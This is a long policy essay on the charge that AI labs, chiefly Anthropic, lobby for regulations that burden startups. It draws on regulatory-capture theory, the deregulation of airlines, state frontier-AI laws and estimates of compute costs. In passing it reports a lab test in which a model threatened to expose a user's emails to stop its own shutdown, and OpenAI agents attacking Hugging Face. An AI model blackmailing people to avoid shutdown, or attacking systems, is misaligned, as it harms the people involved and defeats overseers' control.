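# Do AI Companies Lobby for Policies That Harm Innovation and National Security?

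## The accusation, who makes it, and what would have to be true

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other large firms, they lobby governments over the rules that apply to them. Some ask for more rules, warning that advanced AI could cause severe harm. Since 2025, prominent critics have argued that these warnings serve the companies themselves, because the rules would hold back smaller competitors, and that the rules would also slow American innovation and help China. Most of this criticism is aimed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Other critics argue that the companies' lobbying weakens rules the public needs.

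The best-known statement of the charge came from David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules or regulators to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity.

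The exchange stemmed from a dispute about who should regulate AI. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed in Congress, endorsed a California AI safety bill.

Sacks widened the charge on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, saying that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which a company would need government permission to release a new model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. For models, this describes an approval regime, in which a developer may release a model only if a government, or an evaluator it authorises, does not block it. For chips, it describes very broad export controls, which are government limits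 on selling or transferring goods or technology abroad. Sacks's October charge had been about Anthropic's strategy, but MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site that published his March remarks, noted that he now allowed that the company might be acting from ideology and not from a wish to shut out competitors. He called the result capture "regardless", because it would give big companies "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

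By September 2026 Sacks was addressing OpenAI as well. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks thought the two companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. He questioned the independence of METR, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices).

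The national security argument is that any rule that slows American developers helps Chinese ones. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" clamping down on innovation, "we could lose the AI race" to China (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

### Three policies, three kinds of harm

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, makes the whole case in a short Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He attributes three policies to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and argues that each would cause harm in a different way.

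| Policy, as Miller describes it | How he says it does harm |
|---|---|
| Limits on open models, through federal power to block models that fail independent testing | Only rich companies can afford the tests; users of open models have to buy access from firms like Anthropic |
| Mandatory compliance rules | Anthropic can staff a compliance department and a ten-person startup cannot |
| Export controls on chips | China responded to the 2022 controls by spending billions on its own chip industry, which now competes with America's |

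These open models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. In Miller's analogy, the makers of patented medicines design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market.

Miller's argument is clear, but he gives no figures for what testing or compliance would cost, and the first policy on his list is partly his reading of where Amodei's proposal would lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. If the exemption works, the ten-person startup would not have to go through testing. Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

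Exempting smaller firms might not work, for two reasons. First, many proposals exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Second, a startup that trains no models but builds its product on someone else's open-weight model is exempt from the testing rule and still suffers if the rule keeps that model off the market.

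### What each side stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this argument has money or standing at stake. Venture investors own shares in startups that would bear compliance costs and in companies that depend on cheap open models. Chip sellers such as Nvidia lose revenue when export controls block sales. Developers of open-weight models would face testing before release, and their market would shrink if buyers came to see such models as dangerous. Officials defend the policy of the administration they serve. Sacks has been both an investor and an official. He left the czar's post in March 2026 and has since helped lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Axios asked whether it was hypocritical of him to accuse anyone of capture when he and others on the White House AI team come from moneyed Silicon Valley interests. Miller advises on regulation for a living, and his byline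 names no clients.

Free-market scholars and think tanks, by contrast, have a stake mostly in a general view of the state, which their donors tend to share. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the academic version of the charge, arguing that lawmakers panic over each new technology, that large incumbents shape the resulting statutes, and that the general law of torts, contracts and fraud would have worked better. This is close to Sacks's preference for product liability, but Dickinson is a law professor with no evident commercial interest. This camp is also divided. Ball, who was a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center when he wrote, distrusts a central AI regulator but holds that free societies have a legitimate interest in guarding against catastrophic misuse of frontier AI.

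Anthropic's interests are just as plain. By December 2025 it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, as its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). It sells access to closed models, so obstacles to open-weight ones would help it. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors. Its reputation for caution helps it recruit researchers who care about safety, though Axios judged that the same stance would not help it in Trump's Washington. Its defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks's post, is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in it.

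Safety advocates are people or groups who argue for rules against severe AI risks. They count as independent when no frontier lab employs or funds them. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an advocate's grants, job and influence may still grow with public alarm. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had these incentives in mind when he attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to make law for the whole country.

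AI developers do not form a single lobby, and one lab may be paying to defeat a rule that another requests. Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, the California bill, and that it wanted stricter chip controls than the administration did. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's side in a single word. Bove reported that other AI companies cheered the administration's loosening of the rules. Rival camps also spend money on elections, partly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

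### How a safety rule can enrich the firms it binds

The idea behind the accusation comes from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, an article of 1971. Economists had commonly assumed that governments regulate in order to protect the public. Stigler's thesis was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (He never used the words "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation*, observe; the label came to attach to his article anyway.)

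Quotas on imported oil, officially justified by national defence, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler argued that the oil industry would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner it attracted, whereas a quota let them keep the gain. From this, he hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms and hold back substitutes, as butter producers would like to do to margarine. Open-weight models are roughly that kind of substitute for the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

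One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train, a difference that road damage can't explain. Across all 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheeled trucks depended on how many trucks farmers owned, how exposed the local railways were to competition from trucks, and how good the roads were. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation. The limits therefore reflected both the railways' interests and the real fragility of the roads.

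Stigler also thought that politics limits what big firms can get. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received an allowance equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. A frontier lab that asks the government to intervene in its industry therefore cannot be sure of setting the terms.

Later economists kept Stigler's insight but made somewhat narrower claims. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article, with the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Sam Peltzman, who had developed Stigler's theory, came to a milder view that bears directly on AI. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that he accepts a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive,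 and established companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove many small banks out of business.

Stigler wrote about industries. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) is a better guide to how a single firm seeks an advantage over others in its industry. A firm raises its rivals' costs when it gains an advantage by backing a rule that burdens them more than itself. A price war costs the attacker money now in the hope of profit later, while a rule that burdens rivals can be profitable at once, even if none of them goes bankrupt. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

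Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm sells until the cost of producing one more unit equals the market price. A new rule raises that cost, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm can now sell its old output at a price higher by some amount Δp. The rule has also raised its own average cost, by ΔAC. So the rule is sure to pay the dominant firm if

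Δp > ΔAC.

Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a rule costs a big firm $1 a unit and small firms $5, and that the price at which the big firm can sell the same quantity as before rises by $3. The big firm then earns an extra $2 a unit, so it would be rational for it to lobby for the rule despite the compliance cost. The price increase, Δp, depends on how easily customers can switch to something outside the market. If they can switch easily, the price hardly moves and the firm doesn't profit from the rule. A free model that the rule doesn't cover would therefore spoil the profit from a rule on paid models.

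Salop and Scheffman ask separately whether the strategy is profitable, whether it injures competitors, and whether it leaves consumers worse off. Consumers may gain even at a higher price if the strategy makes them value the product more, and a safety standard that buyers trust could have that effect.

None of this requires anyone to lie about danger. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle described reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid of losing them. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut down legal competition.

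In AI policy, the critics cast safety advocates as the Baptists, who support regulation on principle, and Anthropic as the bootlegger, who profits from it. But a company can both believe in regulation and profit from it. The other side also includes both scholars who distrust regulation on principle and investors or chip sellers who profit when there is less of it. Showing that a company stands to profit doesn't settle whether the safety advocates are right about the risks.

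### Airlines before 1978

American aviation is the standard case of capture. From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The airlines had asked for regulation. Elizabeth Bailey, who served on the Board in its last years, writes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that it admitted no new trunk carriers, its term for the major airlines on the busiest routes, between 1938 and 1976. It turned down scores of applications.

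A few airlines flew only within California, largely beyond the Board's reach, and their fares showed how much this cost passengers. In 1974 Pacific Southwest charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Regulated carriers charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, nearly twice as much per mile. Senate hearings in 1975 examined possible reasons for the difference. The two routes carried similar numbers of people, and the weather added no cost. Both Pacific Southwest and American Airlines used the Boeing 727-200, but Pacific Southwest fitted 158 seats and filled 60 per cent of them, while American fitted 121 and filled 55 per cent. The airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of a gap that ran to $20 or $30 on most routes.

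Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, although the major airlines and their unions resisted. Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30 per cent lower than the old formula would have set, a gain to consumers of about $28 billion that year. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, raise concerns about unstable profits and the market power of dominant airlines, but find little reason to question the decision to deregulate.

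The parallel with AI is limited. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety, and the 1978 law left it in charge, so Congress could remove the barrier to entry without changing any safety rules. In a law that requires testing of AI models, the same clause may be both the barrier and the safeguard.

### Four claims, each needing its own evidence

To say that a company lobbies for a policy that harms innovation and national security is to make at least four claims.

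1. Request: the company asked for the policy.
2. Influence: its asking made a difference to what the government did.
3. Competition: the policy slows innovation or shields incumbents.
4. Security: the policy leaves the country less secure than the realistic alternative would.

A company's request is usually the easiest part to establish, from testimony, letters and endorsements, but it doesn't prove that the company influenced the outcome. Anthropic's endorsement of a California bill is weak evidence for Sacks's claim that the company is "principally responsible" for a wave of state legislation. Legislators have voters, rivals and convictions of their own, and one company's support for one bill cannot explain the 1,200 laws he worried about at Davos.

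We can't infer a law's effects from a lab's influence over it. A lab might be decisive in passing a law that exempts every smaller firm. It might also oppose a law, lose, and find a few years later that compliance costs have driven its competitors out of the market.

A policy can harm competition without harming national security, or harm security without harming competition. Drug approval burdens small companies but also keeps bad drugs away from patients, and a testing rule for AI could likewise burden small labs but still stop a model that would have helped someone build a weapon. If Miller is right that chip controls spurred China to build a stronger chip industry, the controls have weakened the United States without putting any barrier in the way of American AI startups. Higher costs for Chinese AI developers don't count against the controls, because raising those costs is their purpose.

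Much then depends on what counts as the "realistic alternative" to a rule. The fair comparison is with whatever would probably be in place otherwise, but defenders like to compare the rule with catastrophe, and opponents like to compare it with a free market in which nothing goes wrong. For model testing, Sacks's alternative is product liability and market pressure. Liability works mainly after the event, though, and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic. Whether liability is enough therefore depends on how likely the worst harms are, and the two sides disagree about that. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Amodei, in the June 2026 essay that Miller attacks, wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

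Motive is not one of the four claims, because a company can ask for a good or bad rule whether it is sincere or cynical. Sacks himself set the question of motive aside in March 2026. Motive does matter in deciding how far to trust statements that outsiders can't check, such as a lab's account of what its unreleased models can do or a chip seller's forecast of what a lost sale to China will cost.

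## State AI safety laws and the charge that they hurt startups

In an October 2025 post, Sacks claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a wave of state AI rules and that the rules were damaging startups. At the time, only one state had enacted a law on severe risks from frontier models, and it was not yet in force. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier, on 29 September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, but the governor had not signed it. No startup had yet had to comply with either measure, though investors may react to laws they expect.

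### From SB 1047 to Massachusetts

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year.

Anthropic sent two letters about SB 1047. The first, in July 2024, offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. The company objected to letting the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency for frontier models. Wiener made many of the changes. In the second letter, on 21 August, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he wasn't certain. Critics sometimes mention only the first letter. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that the company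 publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. Anthropic did ask for a weaker bill, but it gave the amended one lukewarm support.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that AI safety rules should be federal. So did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

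Republicans in Washington proposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei attacked in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025. He described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user cancelled a plan to shut it down (summarized in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). Labs were disclosing such results voluntarily, and he argued that they might have less incentive to do so as models grew more capable. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard, which could supersede state laws, as the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off* explains. The Senate then struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, a margin that one company's lobbying can hardly explain.

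Wiener came back with SB 53. A California Legislature analysis (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three days after the Assembly amended it. The endorsement was valuable because no other major lab gave one and it let Wiener say that the industry was divided. But by then he had been working on the subject for more than a year and a half.

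New York's bill fits Sacks's account even less well, because Anthropic, which he would later accuse of ignoring the risk to startups, raised that concern itself. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly called its key definitions unclear and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents very short. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies". PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta made similar arguments. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, replied to such critics that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

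Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite brought the act into line with California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

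In Illinois, the two labs were at first backing rival bills, Fortune (2026) reported in April. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability even for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. By the summer both companies supported a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Schweikert (2026) wrote in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states pass matching laws that in effect become the rules for the rest of the country.

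Anthropic has since called for stricter rules. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. According to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last, while OpenAI wants all states to have matching rules.

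The two strategies conflict in Massachusetts. The state's Senate and House have passed different versions of an economic development bill, and only the Senate's includes rules for frontier AI. Under the Senate version, large developers would have to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The reviewers would judge the model itself, regardless of the developer's own guidelines, and the findings would be public. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

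Anthropic calls the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI oppose it, and OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. Companies would not have to wait for the state's permission, so the length of any delay would depend on how much staff time and access the reviewers need.

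The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2, and the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. They were still deadlocked on 3 December, and the bill dies if they don't agree by 5 January 2027. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) tracks the bill's progress.

### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

The state AI safety laws of 2025 are not examples of AI companies lobbying for policies that harm innovation or national security. Legislators and advocacy groups initiated all three bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 late, and criticized RAISE.

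The word "frenzy" is also misleading if it refers to laws of this kind, because most state AI bills concern other things. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law. Only three states have frontier safety laws. Support for regulation also extends beyond the states where Anthropic has campaigned. In March 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found Republican legislators in several conservative states who wanted to pass AI safety bills, citing children, jobs and privacy, but feared angering the White House.

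Sacks's charge fits 2026 better than it fit 2025. Anthropic now openly urges states to pass stricter AI safety laws than one another, and it is the only leading lab that supports the country's strictest proposal, in Massachusetts. Even so, Barry Finegold, the senator behind that proposal, already had his own frontier AI bill before the legislature by October 2025 (Massachusetts Senate, 2025). He and his colleagues have also had new reasons to worry. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* linked the debate to growing concern about rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's support for these bills is important, and in Massachusetts perhaps decisive. Both sides now also fund election campaigns, partly to shape state laws.

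### What the California and New York laws require

The two statutes share most of their wording, including a two-step definition of who must comply. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a lab owned by a big corporation can meet the revenue threshold even if its own sales are low.

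Both laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

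SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most of its requirements on the large developers. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, use outside evaluators and protect the model's parameters from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and, about every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

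A smaller frontier developer has lighter duties. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

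Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation would equal 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An employee could still sue a smaller developer under the whistleblower rules.

The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and goes further in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. A large developer pays up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. If the developer is a private company, the statement must name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Large developers share the cost of the state office that supervises them. The act exempts universities doing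 academic research.

Neither state judges whether a model is safe enough to release. New York does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without a current filing and payment, which is closer to registering a business than to an approval regime. (The RAISE Act as first passed was another matter, since it would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.)

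### What 10²⁶ operations cost

How many startups could cross the threshold? An advanced AI chip of the kind many labs have used, Nvidia's H100, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Training never keeps it fully busy, so suppose it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million. At $1.50 it would cost $104 million, and at $3, $208 million. A company with 10,000 such chips would need more than nine months. None of this includes researchers' pay, data or failed experiments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the original RAISE Act paired the same 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of $100 million, so New York's legislators apparently had similar numbers in mind.

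Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the laws classify developers. The first is a startup that adapts an open-weight model and has $2 million in revenue. The second is a challenger that has spent $160 million of the money it raised on training one model of its own, but has only $50 million in revenue. The third is a frontier lab with billions in revenue.

| Law | Ten-person startup | Well-funded challenger | Frontier lab |
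|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Outside the law | Basic disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower rules; no civil penalty | All duties; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, as first passed | Outside the law | All duties; up to $10 million, then $30 million | All duties; up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, as amended | Outside the law | Basic disclosure and incident reports; no civil penalty | All duties, a filing and a fee; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
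| Illinois SB 315 | Outside the law | Roughly as in California; no audit | All duties, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

On the most natural reading, a startup that adds a little training to a downloaded model is not a frontier developer under the California and New York laws. Both laws add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training run, but they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The startup supplies only the part used for fine-tuning.

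Under the original RAISE Act, the challenger would have had the same duties as Google while earning $50 million a year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. This change moved the challenger into the lighter category. Clark's warning about smaller companies was therefore reasonable for a firm like this one, but not for a ten-person startup.

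### Evidence on cost and investment

Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and critics of the laws tend not to give figures. As a hypothetical example, a lab that needed twenty full-time compliance staff at $400,000 each would spend $8 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The same expense would bankrupt a ten-person startup, so whether the laws hurt startups depends almost entirely on the exemption for companies below that line.

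Statistics can't yet show whether these laws hurt startups. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. AI investment has also been growing for reasons unrelated to SB 53, so a rise or fall in funding since January 2026 wouldn't show whether the law hurt startups. A fairer test would compare companies just above and just below the laws' thresholds, but very few companies are near them.

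Critics therefore look to Europe, where a sweeping technology law did hurt small firms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data, took effect across the European Union in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the entry of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of app demand and entry, they estimated that the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. No one can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so much of this loss comes from apps that were never launched but would have succeeded.

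*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to US deals, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The comparison covers only the first months under the law, when uncertainty was greatest. It also overstates the worldwide loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, because that would have raised the US figures while lowering the EU ones.

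These findings are serious and support a general worry that compliance costs weigh most on small firms. They don't transfer well to SB 53, because the GDPR applies to a one-person app developer as well as to Google, while California's law exempts the app developer entirely. GDPR fines can also reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European experience is better evidence about state AI laws that reach ordinary businesses, such as chatbot rules, because a small company can run a chatbot without training a frontier model.

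### Fifty regimes and a moving threshold

A stronger objection to the state laws is that fifty different ones would be intolerable, even if each might be tolerable alone. A law that is harmless to startups now may also become harmful later.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They say that proposals like those in California and New York impose costs far beyond the state, and that these costs far outweigh the local benefits. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state tends to set the rule for everyone. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, but the point about spillovers holds regardless. President Trump took the same side in December 2025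 with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state laws so that companies would not face "50 discordant" standards, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

So far, the frontier laws have grown more alike. California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a de facto national compliance standard". The second description fits better for now, because labs can mostly comply with all the laws at once. A lab that reports every incident within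 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day limit. The laws would conflict if two states made incompatible demands, such as different testing methods for the same risk.

Massachusetts would end the uniformity among state laws. If Anthropic's strategy works and states compete on strictness, a developer could face a new kind of evaluation every year or two. Anthropic says it would prefer a single federal law, provided that law is strict enough. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law that addresses catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). It has since drafted its own federal bill, and the draft's leak in October put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

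The text of SB 53 supports the second half of the objection, that thresholds will tighten. The legislature found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, so duties there can grow without another legislative vote. Duties have already grown from one state to the next. A California Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030. Wiener's final bill dropped that requirement, but Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028.

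The rules would tighten somewhat as computing got cheaper, even without amendment. If the price of a given amount of computation halved every two years, today's $139 million training run would cost about $35 million in four years and under $9 million in eight. Many more companies could then cross the 10²⁶ threshold, which is the problem Ball identified with compute thresholds. However, the heavy duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and falling chip prices don't affect that test. California has also ordered its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year so that "frontier developer" continues to mean a company at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, but its instructions imply that the compute threshold should rise as the technology advances.

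Pressure to tighten state AI safety laws comes from industry as well as safety advocates. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, complains that the California and New York laws focus on large developers "without considering the consequence of AI models from smaller developers". If legislators accepted that argument, startups would lose their exemption, partly because of large companies' advocacy.

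### Writing down what large labs already do

Amodei replied to Sacks that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no commercial sense. That is true of startups that build on Claude, but not of ones that hope to replace it. The exemptions in SB 53 are better evidence against the charge. Anthropic said it backed the bill partly because it spares smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens," and the text of the statute supports that claim.

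The laws also require relatively little that is new from large labs. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and Anthropic said in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed. The legislature acted anyway because some developers were disclosing less than others. Voluntary promises are also easy to drop when a competitor is gaining ground. Some free-market scholars find this reasoning persuasive. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

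A law that copies a company's existing practices gives that company an edge, but over different rivals from the ones Sacks had in mind. In Salop and Scheffman's account, a dominant firm profits when a rule raises its small competitors' costs, but SB 53 leaves most small competitors' costs unchanged. Costs rise most for large developers that had been publishing and testing less than Anthropic, and they can afford to catch up. It is harder to judge whether Massachusetts would be different. Reviews every 120 days cost much more than publishing a framework, but the startup and the challenger would still be too small to need them, and Google and OpenAI, which could pay for them as easily as Anthropic, want them removed.

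## Proposals for mandatory testing and government power to block models

No state law passed so far lets a state stop a release because a model failed a test. Some labs have asked for the federal government to have that power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also said the rules shouldn't slow down startups or open-source projects.

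OpenAI later backed away from licensing. At another Senate hearing, in May 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The company's June 2026 proposal includes outside evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that these evaluators could not block a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audits, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred that frontier labs don't expect those audits to be burdensome.

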